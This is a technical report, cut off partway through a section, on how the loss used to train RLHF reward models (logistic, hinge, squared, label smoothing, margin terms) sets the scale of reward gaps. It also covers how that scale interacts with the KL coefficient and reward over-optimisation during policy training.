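# How the preference-learning loss sets the scale of a reward model, and why the scale matters for policy optimisation

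## From rankings to rewards: what the data leave open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals, such as a helpful tone, that nobody knows how to write as a formula but that most people recognise when they compare two answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a second network, the reward model, which scores any answer. In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model in this third step is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning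 term for whatever chooses the actions. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of the later training of language models, alongside methods such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The human judgements in the second step are rankings. Someone who picks answer A over answer B says which is better, but not by how much. The third step, however, uses numerical rewards, and the difference between two rewards affects what the policy learns. The size of that difference comes partly from the human judgements, since disagreements between people give some information about how close the choice was. The rest comes from the training set-up, mainly the loss, which is the function that reward-model training minimises.

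### How a choice becomes a score

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described an early version of the pipeline for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They sampled four responses to a prompt from a language model and asked a person to pick the best. They didn't ask for scores because people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Later work mostly uses two responses, but the logic is the same.

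Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers did the four-way task themselves, on sentiment and on summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

The reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added on top, which turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. To fit these numbers to choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength and supposes that a response wins a comparison in proportion to its share of the two strengths. If the strength is e to the power of the reward, as Lambert sets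 out, the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second is

p = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference matters. Call p the preference probability and the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one the reward gap, d. A gap of 0 means a coin flip. A gap of 1.10 means that three judges in four would choose the first response, and a gap of 2.20 means nine in ten. (The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, and 1.10 and 2.20 are the logarithms of 3 and 9.) Training usually minimises −log σ(d), averaged over the data, which goes by the name of the logistic loss.

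### Shifting and stretching

Adding the same constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any preference probability, because the difference (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) is still r₁ − r₂. No amount of comparison data can therefore determine c. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats all reward functions that differ in this way as members of one class. A reward of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 4 on one prompt and a 2 on another do not show that the first answer was better.

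Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but a gap of 1.10 becomes 2.20, and the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-reward response rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward scale, meaning the overall size of the gaps, therefore determines how often the model predicts people would agree on which response is better.

A preference dataset rarely shows how often labellers would prefer A to B for any given pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labellers to check agreement, and collected only one answer for each of the others. If p is the probability that a labeller prefers A, a single "A is better" is compatible with both p = 0.55 and p = 0.99. The reward model can still learn something about p by generalising from many similar pairs, because mixed verdicts on those pairs reduce the gap between the rewards it assigns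 to A and B. But where the data are thin or one-sided, the size of the gap depends on other things, including the choice of loss, which the next section covers.

The data also leave the scale of the rewards open, although the usual formula hides this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, include an explicit noise scale s in the Bradley-Terry model, dividing the reward difference by s before applying the sigmoid. (They call it β, which has a different meaning below.) Doubling both s and all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. The standard formula sets s to 1, which makes the labellers' inconsistency the unit of reward. If careful and hurried labellers compare equally good sets of answers, the resulting reward models should therefore have different scales, with larger gaps for the careful group.

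### What the policy does with the gap

A policy that simply chased reward would drift into whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, so the standard objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With π for the policy and π₀ for the model it started from, the aim for each prompt is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the starting model's. A larger KL coefficient β penalises that movement more heavily. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model is valid, and partly to keep the text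 coherent when labellers had judged only its style.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π* gives each response its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e to the power of reward over β and divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

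For two responses the constant Z(x) cancels, and what remains is short:

final odds = starting odds × exp(d/β).

Adding a constant to every reward has no effect here either, so it does no harm that the comparisons could not determine that constant. The scale does have an effect, because reward enters only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward is therefore equivalent to halving β.

If the starting model gives two responses equal probability and β is 0.5, a reward gap of 1.10 makes the optimal policy produce the higher-reward response exp(2.2), or about 9, times as often as the other. A gap of 2.20 raises the ratio to exp(4.4), or about 81. The reward model ranks the responses the same way in both cases. The table adds a smaller gap and a smaller β.

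| Reward gap d | Preference probability p | Final odds at β = 0.5 | Final odds at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.63 | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 81 to 1 | about 6,600 to 1 |

If the gaps are calibrated, so that σ(d) is the share of judges who prefer the response, then exp(d) is the odds among judges, and the policy's odds are exp(d) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, a 3-to-1 split among judges becomes a 3-to-1 split in the policy's answers. At β = 0.5, the odds are squared, and the split becomes 9 to 1. If the reward model's gaps are twice too large, a developer who has chosen β = 0.5 gets the fourth power, or 81 to 1. The developer could not detect this error from the ranking of responses, which is the same in both cases.

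Small values of β strongly amplify reward gaps. At β = 0.05, a value used in practice, a gap of 0.1 gives odds of about 7 to 1, although it means that only 52.5% of judges prefer the response. Real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, so these figures show which way optimisation pushes the policy, not where it will end up. The worry is still reasonable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about errors in combining different people's views. A flaw that looks minor in the reward model can grow during policy optimisation, because a small gap can shift a large amount of probability.

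### When the scale can be ignored

The reward scale does not always matter, because a developer who knows that the rewards are twice as large as they should be can correct the error completely by doubling β. *IncentRL* (2026), which analyses a penalised objective of the same form, concludes that β = 1 is not a universally "balanced" setting. A value of β copied from another experiment is therefore suitable only to the extent that the two reward scales match.

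Adjusting the learning rate, the size of each training step, cannot replace adjusting β here. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training that over-samples rewarded outputs, which multiplies the reward by a factor α but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. This divides the penalty's strength relative to the reward by α, and a new learning rate cannot restore it because the objective itself has changed. In an experiment with α above 1, the objective that training actually followed kept rising, while the intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. With α below 1, the intended objective did not fall, but training levelled off at a much lower reward.

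Some procedures avoid the problem. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the ranking matters. A fixed KL budget also makes the overall scale irrelevant, because doubling every reward does not change which policy earns the most reward within a KL divergence of K from the starting model. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues approximated such a budget by adjusting β by up to 2% per update to hold the KL divergence near a target. They did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds had ended at quite different distances from the starting model. They also normalised the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses.

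These remedies work only for a single constant that multiplies every reward, so they fail if the loss stretches some gaps more than others. Suppose the rewards are right on one kind of prompt and twice as large as they should be on another. Both kinds share one β, so any value that suits the first makes the KL penalty too weak on the second. A KL budget averaged over prompts does not help either, since the policy will use more of it wherever the rewards are inflated. Several methods later in this report change the gaps unevenly, some on purpose, and then no adjustment of β can make two reward models equivalent.

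### A bottleneck, and a measure that ignores its width

In this pipeline, the labellers' judgements of a response reach the policy only as a single number, the reward model's score. The usual check on that score before training the policy is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap between the two scores. Multiplying every reward by ten, or replacing each gap with a tiny one of the same sign, therefore leaves accuracy unchanged but greatly changes the optimal policy at a fixed β.

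*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) makes a broader version of this complaint, which it calls "objective mismatch". The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent plans using learned predictions of its surroundings, and better predictions do not always produce better plans. The paper argues that reward model training, policy training and evaluation of the finished product are numerically separate parts of RLHF. It says developers tend to assume that progress on one means progress on the others, which nobody had shown. It notes that reward models in practice reached at most 60–75% agreement with held-out human judgements, and it calls for other tests, including tests of calibration and consistency. It is a position paper that argues from existing literature, and reward scale is not its main subject. But it identifies the habit of treating a reward model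 with good accuracy as a good thing to optimise, which lets scale go unexamined.

Later measurements support the general complaint, but the result depends on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder accuracy test, with one correct response among four, and compared reward models' scores on it with their performance in later use. For best-of-16 sampling, the correlation was 0.87 across 113 reward models. The relationship was much weaker across 17 reward models used to train policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the standard algorithm for this step). Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 could produce policies of about the same quality, and some high-scoring models produced poor ones.

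One would expect this pattern if best-of-n uses only the ranking and PPO also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards. But Malik and colleagues attribute the worst failures to reward models that started from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts. Their experiment does not separate these causes from scale. They set β at 0.05 in their main runs, so doubling a reward model's gaps would have had the same effect as halving β to 0.025, unless the software normalised the scores first. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) identifies another property that accuracy does not measure, the variance of the rewards over a policy's own responses, which a later section covers.

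Malik and colleagues included one set of questions where the size of reward differences affects the result. These questions have many equally good answers ("name a color of the rainbow"), and a reward model does well if the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" loses marks, even if it scores both above every wrong answer. Because the test compares the margin with the spread, it can detect when some differences are stretched more than others, but not when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive constant.

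### Over-optimisation

A reward model's ranking is never entirely correct, although the discussion so far has assumed it is, and its errors make the scale more important. A policy optimised hard enough for high reward starts to produce responses that the reward model overrates. True quality then falls while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it systematically.

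Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. The score from this "gold" reward model counts as the truth within the experiment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. It followed k(a − b·k) for best-of-n and k(a − b·log k) for reinforcement learning, where k is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than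 a curve fitted after the fact. The gold score declined less with larger proxies and with more comparisons.

Their labels are also an example of data that leave the scale open. The gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, so a tiny difference in score and a huge one produced the same label. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies came out miscalibrated, and they rescaled the proxy scores afterwards using a validation set with soft labels, which give probabilities instead of a single preferred response. They could leave this until after the experiments because almost all of their runs had no KL penalty. Scale does not affect best-of-n, as noted above, and they judged that it probably had no effect on reinforcement learning, since Adam, the optimiser they used, adjusts for the overall size of the loss.

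In the one set of runs where they varied the KL penalty, it behaved like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, and a stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. If it holds, a larger reward scale with β fixed weakens the penalty relative to the reward and lets the policy move further along a curve that eventually turns down. Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy, so that one can train the policy directly on preference pairs, with β times the log-ratio of policy to starting model acting as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for such methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward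 model.

How far a policy can move before over-optimisation sets in depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the maximum gain by only about a tenth, ignoring constants. They advise increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the data, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation. A developer who fixes β instead of the budget cannot follow that advice without knowing the reward scale. In the two-response example above, a reward gap of 1.10 moves the policy 0.37 nats (the natural unit of KL divergence) from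 its starting point, while a gap of 2.20 moves it 0.63 nats, with the same ranking and the same β.

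## The same preferences under logistic, hinge and squared losses

Training a reward model on pairs is a classification problem, in which the network predicts which of two responses a judge picked, so other classification losses can replace the logistic loss. Two of them recur in work on language models. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), comes from support vector machines. It falls in a straight line as the reward gap d grows, reaches zero at a gap of 1 (the margin) and stays there. The squared loss, (d − 1)², is zero at a gap of 1 and rises on both sides of it. With enough data, reward models trained with any of the three losses rank a pair of responses the same way, but the distance between the two rewards depends on the loss.

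### The best gap under each loss

Suppose a share p of judges prefers response A to response B, with p above 0.5, and let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. Call the loss f. A vote for A adds f(d) to the total, and a vote for B adds f(−d), since the gap has the opposite sign from B's side. Over many votes the average loss is

p · f(d) + (1 − p) · f(−d),

and the best gap is the d that makes this smallest.

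The average logistic loss has slope σ(d) − p. This is zero when σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds among judges.

For the hinge loss, the average between gaps of −1 and 1 is 1 − (2p − 1)d, which falls as d grows, more steeply for a larger majority. Past a gap of 1, the votes for A add nothing, while the votes for B add (1 − p)(1 + d), which rises with d. The minimum is therefore at a gap of 1 for every p between 0.5 and 1.

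For the squared loss, the slope is 2(d − (2p − 1)), so the loss is smallest when the gap d equals 2p − 1, the share of votes for A minus the share for B.

| Preference probability p | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |

Applying the sigmoid to the logistic gap gives the vote share p, and this gap has no upper limit. The squared-loss gap d also determines the vote share, through p = (1 + d)/2, but it cannot exceed 1. The hinge gap depends only on which response has the majority, so a 60% majority and a 99% majority give the same gap.

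Training a policy on these rewards widens the differences. With β at 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, raising the majority from 90% to 99% increases the optimal policy's odds of choosing the preferred response from 81 to 1 to about 9,800 to 1 under the logistic loss. Under the squared loss, the odds rise from 5 to 1 to 7 to 1, and under the hinge loss they stay at 7.4 to 1. Choosing a different β for each loss can't make the policies agree at every majority. For close votes, the logistic gap is about twice the squared-loss gap, so halving β for the squared-loss model would make those two policies roughly agree, but at a 99% majority the logistic gap is nearly five times the squared-loss gap.

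These gaps are the best for each pair alone. A reward model gives each response a single number, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If judges prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 9 to 1, Bradley-Terry predicts 27 to 1 for A over C. Under the logistic loss, the best gaps for the first two pairs are their log-odds, 1.10 and 2.20, which sum to 3.30, the best gap for A over C. Under the squared loss, the first two gaps are 0.50 and 0.80, which sum to 1.30, but the best gap for A over C is 0.93. The fitted rewards are then a compromise that depends on the pairs in the dataset.

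*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows the form of this compromise: up to a constant, the squared loss makes a response's reward its average win rate against the responses in the data (twice the win rate, in the units used here). *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the optimal policy for a method based on the squared loss, and the formula depends directly on how the compared responses were sampled. In the example above, if the dataset draws its responses equally from A and B, the gap between them is 0.50. If eight in ten responses are C, one in ten is A and one in ten is B, the gap between A and B shrinks to 0.20, because both now win most of their comparisons. The judges' verdicts on A against B are the same in both datasets, and the logistic gap would be 1.10 in both, provided that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

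### One label per pair

Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, so the observed share is always 100%. With p = 1, the best gap is 1 under the squared loss, any value of at least 1 under the hinge loss, and infinite under the logistic loss.

A network that generalises from similar pairs with mixed verdicts will not follow these formulas exactly. But if it can score every preferred response in the training set above its rejected partner, no finite rewards minimise the logistic loss, because once every pair is ranked correctly, multiplying all the rewards by a constant above 1 always lowers the loss. Tang and colleagues compare the hinge and logistic losses on such data, drawing on the textbook comparison of support vector machines with logistic regression. Both losses lead to a similar boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but minimising the logistic loss drives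 the size of the predictions towards infinity.

The push does weaken. The table shows the gradient weight, which is how strongly a pair still pushes its own gap up during training. A negative weight pushes the gap down.

| Current gap d | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0 | −8 |

The logistic weight is 1 − σ(d), which never reaches zero. As a rough model of training, suppose the gap itself grows at a rate equal to this weight. Starting from zero, the gap would reach 2 after about 8 units of time, 5 after about 150 and 10 after about 22,000. In the long run, ten times as much training adds about 2.3 to the gap. The model ranks the pair correctly as soon as the gap is above zero, so further growth doesn't improve its accuracy on that pair.

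The scale of the finished reward model then depends on when training stops and on what limits the weights, usually weight decay, which penalises large network weights. A simplified version penalises the gap itself by (λ/2)d². The gap then settles where 1 − σ(d) = λd, which gives d ≈ 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and d ≈ 5.2 for λ = 0.001. Two developers with the same data and the same accuracy could therefore get scales that differ by a factor of about 1.5 because they used different penalty strengths, which neither chose with the policy in mind.

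The growth is probably also uneven, because distinctions that the network learns early, or that appear in many training pairs, have more time to widen than rare or subtle ones. A large gap may therefore reflect an easily learned difference, such as length or formatting, as much as a strong preference.

Data selection can make this worse. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) describes a reward model for text and images trained with the logistic loss. It acknowledges that the loss does not calibrate absolute scores, and excludes pairs with equal or nearly equal preference from the training data because they introduce ambiguity. This is a reasonable way to get a cleaner ranking, but it removes the pairs on which labellers disagree most, and only disagreement in the data keeps the score gap small under the logistic loss.

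The hinge loss avoids unbounded growth because its gradient is zero once the gap reaches the margin. If updates on other pairs push a gap to 3, the hinge loss doesn't reduce it. The squared loss does. It gives a gap of 3 in the right direction a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4, the same as a gap of 1 in the wrong direction, so training also shrinks gaps between rewards that were already in the right order. The truncated squared loss, which is (1 − d)² for a gap d up to 1 and zero beyond it, removes that penalty and still has its minimum at 2p − 1 when votes are mixed.

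### Label smoothing

A simpler remedy keeps the logistic loss and changes the labels. Label smoothing replaces the statement "A is better" with "A is better with probability 1 − ε", where ε is a small number that the developer picks. The loss on the pair becomes

(1 − ε) · (−log σ(d)) + ε · (−log σ(−d)) = −log σ(d) + ε · d.

The right-hand side is the ordinary logistic loss plus a penalty of ε times the reward gap. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) derive it in *GRAM* for a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses and outputs "A" or "B". The difference between the raw scores of those two outputs serves as the reward gap.

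A constant pull now opposes the logistic push, and the two balance when σ(d) = 1 − ε. The best gap on a perfectly fitted pair is therefore log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, 2.94 for ε = 0.05 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01. The developer's choice of ε caps the scale, and longer training can only bring the gaps closer to that cap.

Smoothing also compresses gaps that already had a finite optimum. A true preference probability of p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p in the smoothed data. With ε = 0.1, the logistic column of the first table changes from 0.41, 1.10, 2.20 and 4.60 to 0.32, 0.85, 1.52 and 2.11. A smaller β cannot undo this change because the gaps shrink by different proportions, from about a fifth for the smallest to more than half for the largest. When each pair has one label that the network fits perfectly, every gap approaches 2.20, whether the choice was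 obvious or close.

Wang and colleagues introduced smoothing to improve generalisation. They report that it was critical for training their models, but note that it has sometimes harmed language models in other work. Their full method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models on pairs of responses, by 11.0 points over an ordinary reward model and by 5.1 over an ordinary generative one. The method also includes an extra training stage on unlabelled responses, so those gains do not measure the effect of smoothing alone, or its effect on the reward scale. The score this reward model passes to a policy lies between 0 and 1 whatever ε is, because it is the probability that a response beats a reference answer, averaged over both orders of presentation.

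### When preferences are nearly certain

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that unbounded reward gaps make the KL penalty ineffective. In their general objective, the policy maximises, for each prompt, the average of Ψ(p) minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model (they write τ for β). Here p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a comparison response, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the solution is the same as in ordinary RLHF and in direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov and colleagues).

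The log-odds function stretches the ends of the probability scale. Raising a response's share of the votes from 90% to 99% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to nearly 92%. When the vote is unanimous, the reward gap d is infinite, and so is d/β, however large the penalty coefficient β is. The optimal policy therefore never produces the rejected response.

Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous even though people rarely all agree. If four in five judges would prefer A, three independent labels all favour A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. The optimal policy for unanimous labels gives the rejected response zero probability, even though a fifth of judges would have chosen it.

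Azar and colleagues propose setting Ψ to the identity, so that the reward is the vote share, and call the result identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its training loss is a squared error that pushes the difference between the policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one and the starting model's towards 1/(2β). The implied reward gap is ½, rather than 1 as in the squared loss above, only because IPO's targets are 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1.

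With two responses, equal starting probabilities and unanimous judges, the IPO policy produces the preferred response with probability σ(1/(2β)). This probability is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, so β controls the outcome again. Under DPO, the probability goes to 1 for all three values of β.

The experiments are very small. In one, Azar and colleagues trained a policy with three parameters for 18,000 steps on a dataset that ranks three actions consistently, with one comparison for each pair. DPO converged to always choosing the top action at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform starting policy when β was large. At β = 1, the IPO loss is smallest when the three probabilities are about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. These runs confirm the algebra, but they don't show how much the problem matters for a language model that trains for one or two passes over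 its data, which the paper leaves to later work.

They also argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem in practice because the reward model never fits the data completely. Infinite rewards would minimise the loss on unanimous pairs, but training stops at finite ones, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and lacks this protection, though early stopping can replace some of it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same explanation, describing the learned reward function as an important source of regularisation.

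If this is right, the scale of a reward model trained with the logistic loss is partly a useful accident. A developer who trains the reward model for longer, or relaxes its weight decay, weakens the KL penalty during policy optimisation without changing β. Underfitting the reward model keeps the optimum finite, but this protection is limited. At β = 0.05, a modest reward gap of 2 already gives optimal odds of e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷ to 1. The policy stays near its starting model at this β mainly because policy training ends early.

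*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, and so pushes too hard on pairs with a small true difference and too weakly on pairs with a large one. The objection holds for data with one label per pair. But if similar pairs carry mixed labels, their targets partly cancel and the fitted gap shrinks towards the difference in vote shares.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a second objection, that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. Both probabilities could move far from the starting model's while their ratio stays on target. Azar and colleagues give an example in their appendix. If a prompt has three possible responses and the data compare only two, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, because nothing fixes the probability of the third. Ordinary RLHF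 is less prone to this problem because its KL penalty covers every response the policy samples, although the reward of a response unlike any in the data is still a guess.

### Six losses in one family

SLiC, a method from 2023, applies the hinge loss directly to a policy. Tang and colleagues noticed that DPO, SLiC and IPO differ mainly in the function f they apply to the gap, and that older work on classification offers other choices of f. (The original SLiC also has a supervised training term, which they leave out.) They prove that, for any such f, the policy that minimises the direct loss is the optimal KL-penalised policy for the reward function that minimises the same loss. Results about reward models therefore apply to direct methods and vice versa, at least at the exact minimum.

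The table lists the six losses tested. The last column gives the best gap for a single pair, calculated as before.

| Loss | f(d) | Direct method | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^−d) | DPO | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | SLiC | 1 |
| Squared | (d − 1)² | IPO | 2p − 1 |
| Exponential | e^−d | new | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − d)² | new | 2p − 1 |
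| Savage | 1/(1 + e^d)² | new | log(p/(1 − p)) |

Tang and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled a dataset of summaries. They then trained policies on the relabelled data with each loss over a wide range of β, and checked them every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. Every loss eventually led to over-optimisation, and quality peaked at a similar level and KL divergence for all of them.

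The squared and truncated squared losses worked best at a β of about 1, and the others mostly at around 10. With β fixed at a large value, the policy moved least from the starting model under the squared and truncated squared losses, more under the hinge loss, and most under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

Tang and colleagues offer two explanations for this order. Near the starting model, any smooth loss behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by the ratio of f's curvature to its slope at zero, ignoring the sign. The ratio is ½ for the logistic loss, which should therefore need about twice the β. Further from that model, the order depends on whether the push on a large gap fades gradually, as under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, or stops or reverses. The exponential loss has a ratio of 1, the same as the squared loss, but it grouped with the logistic loss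 in the experiment, which suggests that the behaviour at large gaps matters more.

In a second test without a gold model, the researchers trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a language model, judge 2,000 summaries. The choice of β affected the results more than the choice of loss did. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1 and performed about equally well.

On this evidence, the choice of loss mainly changes the reward scale, and tuning β compensates for that. This is a milder conclusion than the first table suggests, since its columns differ in ways that no β can correct. But the training data here were pairs of preferred and rejected responses without vote shares, so the losses had little information about preference strength to keep or discard. The only task was summarisation, and a mixture of prompts on which people agree to very different degrees would be a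 harder test. The comparison also supports treating the losses equally only when developers tune β separately for each. Switching from the logistic loss to the squared loss with the old β changes the reward scale as well as the loss.

### A comparison by accuracy

The best-known comparison of losses for separate reward models is in *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes models trained on 80,000 preference pairs. The paper compares several losses that widen the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, using Gemma-2-27B as the base model. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss had the highest average accuracy on RewardBench, at 93.8%, and the best balance across its four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

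This is a reasonable argument for using the logistic loss as the default for ranking, but it doesn't apply to scale, because accuracy doesn't measure scale. With unlimited data, all the losses in the table above favour the majority's choice, so comparing their accuracy shows how well a model trained with each one learns the ranking from a limited sample.

Later results show that the 93.8 on the 2024 benchmark left much room for improvement on other tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a new series of models on 26 million curated pairs. In one of its comparisons, an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters averages 61.5, a new one with 8 billion averages 82.5, and the smallest new one, with 0.6 billion, averages 68.8. The base models changed along with the data, so the gain cannot be attributed to the data alone.

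### Do the gaps behave like log-odds?

A reward model trained with the logistic loss would have calibrated gaps if it had learned the log-odds. But gaps grow when each pair has a single label, which is a reason to expect miscalibration, and Gao and colleagues did find it in their proxy reward models.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry reward models listed on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in this benchmark has four responses, one of them correct. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, to convert the four scores for each prompt into each response's probability of being the best. They sorted all the predictions into ten bins by size and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of responses that were correct. The average difference is the expected calibration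 error.

Models with low calibration error also tended to have high accuracy. The link was strong but imperfect, and it was strongest for the benchmark's categories on safety and on staying focused on the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is a matter of degree in the first two categories, while in mathematics a small error can make an answer entirely wrong, which makes a model's confidence less informative.

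The study is a useful first measurement across many public models, but it is only indirect evidence on log-odds. The benchmark marks one answer as correct and does not record how people's votes would split. People may split 70 to 30 over a pair in which one answer is plainly correct, so a reward model whose gaps are perfectly calibrated to human preferences could look underconfident on this benchmark.

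The calibration error can also be low for a model whose scale is too small. A reward model that gave all four responses the same score would predict 25% for each, and exactly 25% of the responses are correct, so its error would be zero. A low error is therefore little evidence about the score gaps unless accuracy is also high.

The formula in the study's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley-Terry rewards are logarithms of strengths, so the division should use their exponentials. For scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the printed formula gives the first response a probability of 0.50, and the exponential version gives 0.71. Adding 10 to every score should not change these probabilities, but the printed formula then gives 0.28, while the exponential version still gives 0.71. The main text describes the standard Plackett-Luce model, so the printed formula may be shorthand.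 If the researchers did use raw scores, the reported errors do not test log-odds.

Thies and colleagues also did not compare losses, or check how much of each model's error would disappear if all its rewards were multiplied by one constant. That check would distinguish a wrong overall scale, which a developer can correct through β, from reward gaps that are too wide on some prompts and too narrow on others. They leave to future work how to correct miscalibrated rewards and how such rewards affect the language models trained with them.

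## Margin terms and preference strength in Llama 2 and HelpSteer2-Preference

When a pair has only one label, the size of its reward gap depends on the loss, the length of training and the weight decay. One remedy is to ask annotators how much better the chosen response is, as Meta and NVIDIA do, with answers such as "significantly better" or "slightly better". According to Lambert, most developers who have these ratings still train only on which response was preferred. Those who use the ratings have mostly put them into the logistic loss in one of two ways, which affect the reward scale differently.

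### Subtracting the strength or multiplying by it

Give each strength label a number m, larger for stronger preferences. The margin form subtracts m from the reward gap d:

−log σ(d − m).

The scaled form multiplies the pair's loss by m:

−m · log σ(d).

With a margin, a gap of d has the loss that a gap of d − m would have under the plain logistic loss, so the reward model needs a gap larger by m to reach the same loss. Suppose judges prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and every vote carries a margin of 1 in favour of whichever response it picks. The average loss is

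0.75 · (−log σ(d − 1)) + 0.25 · (−log σ(−d − 1)).

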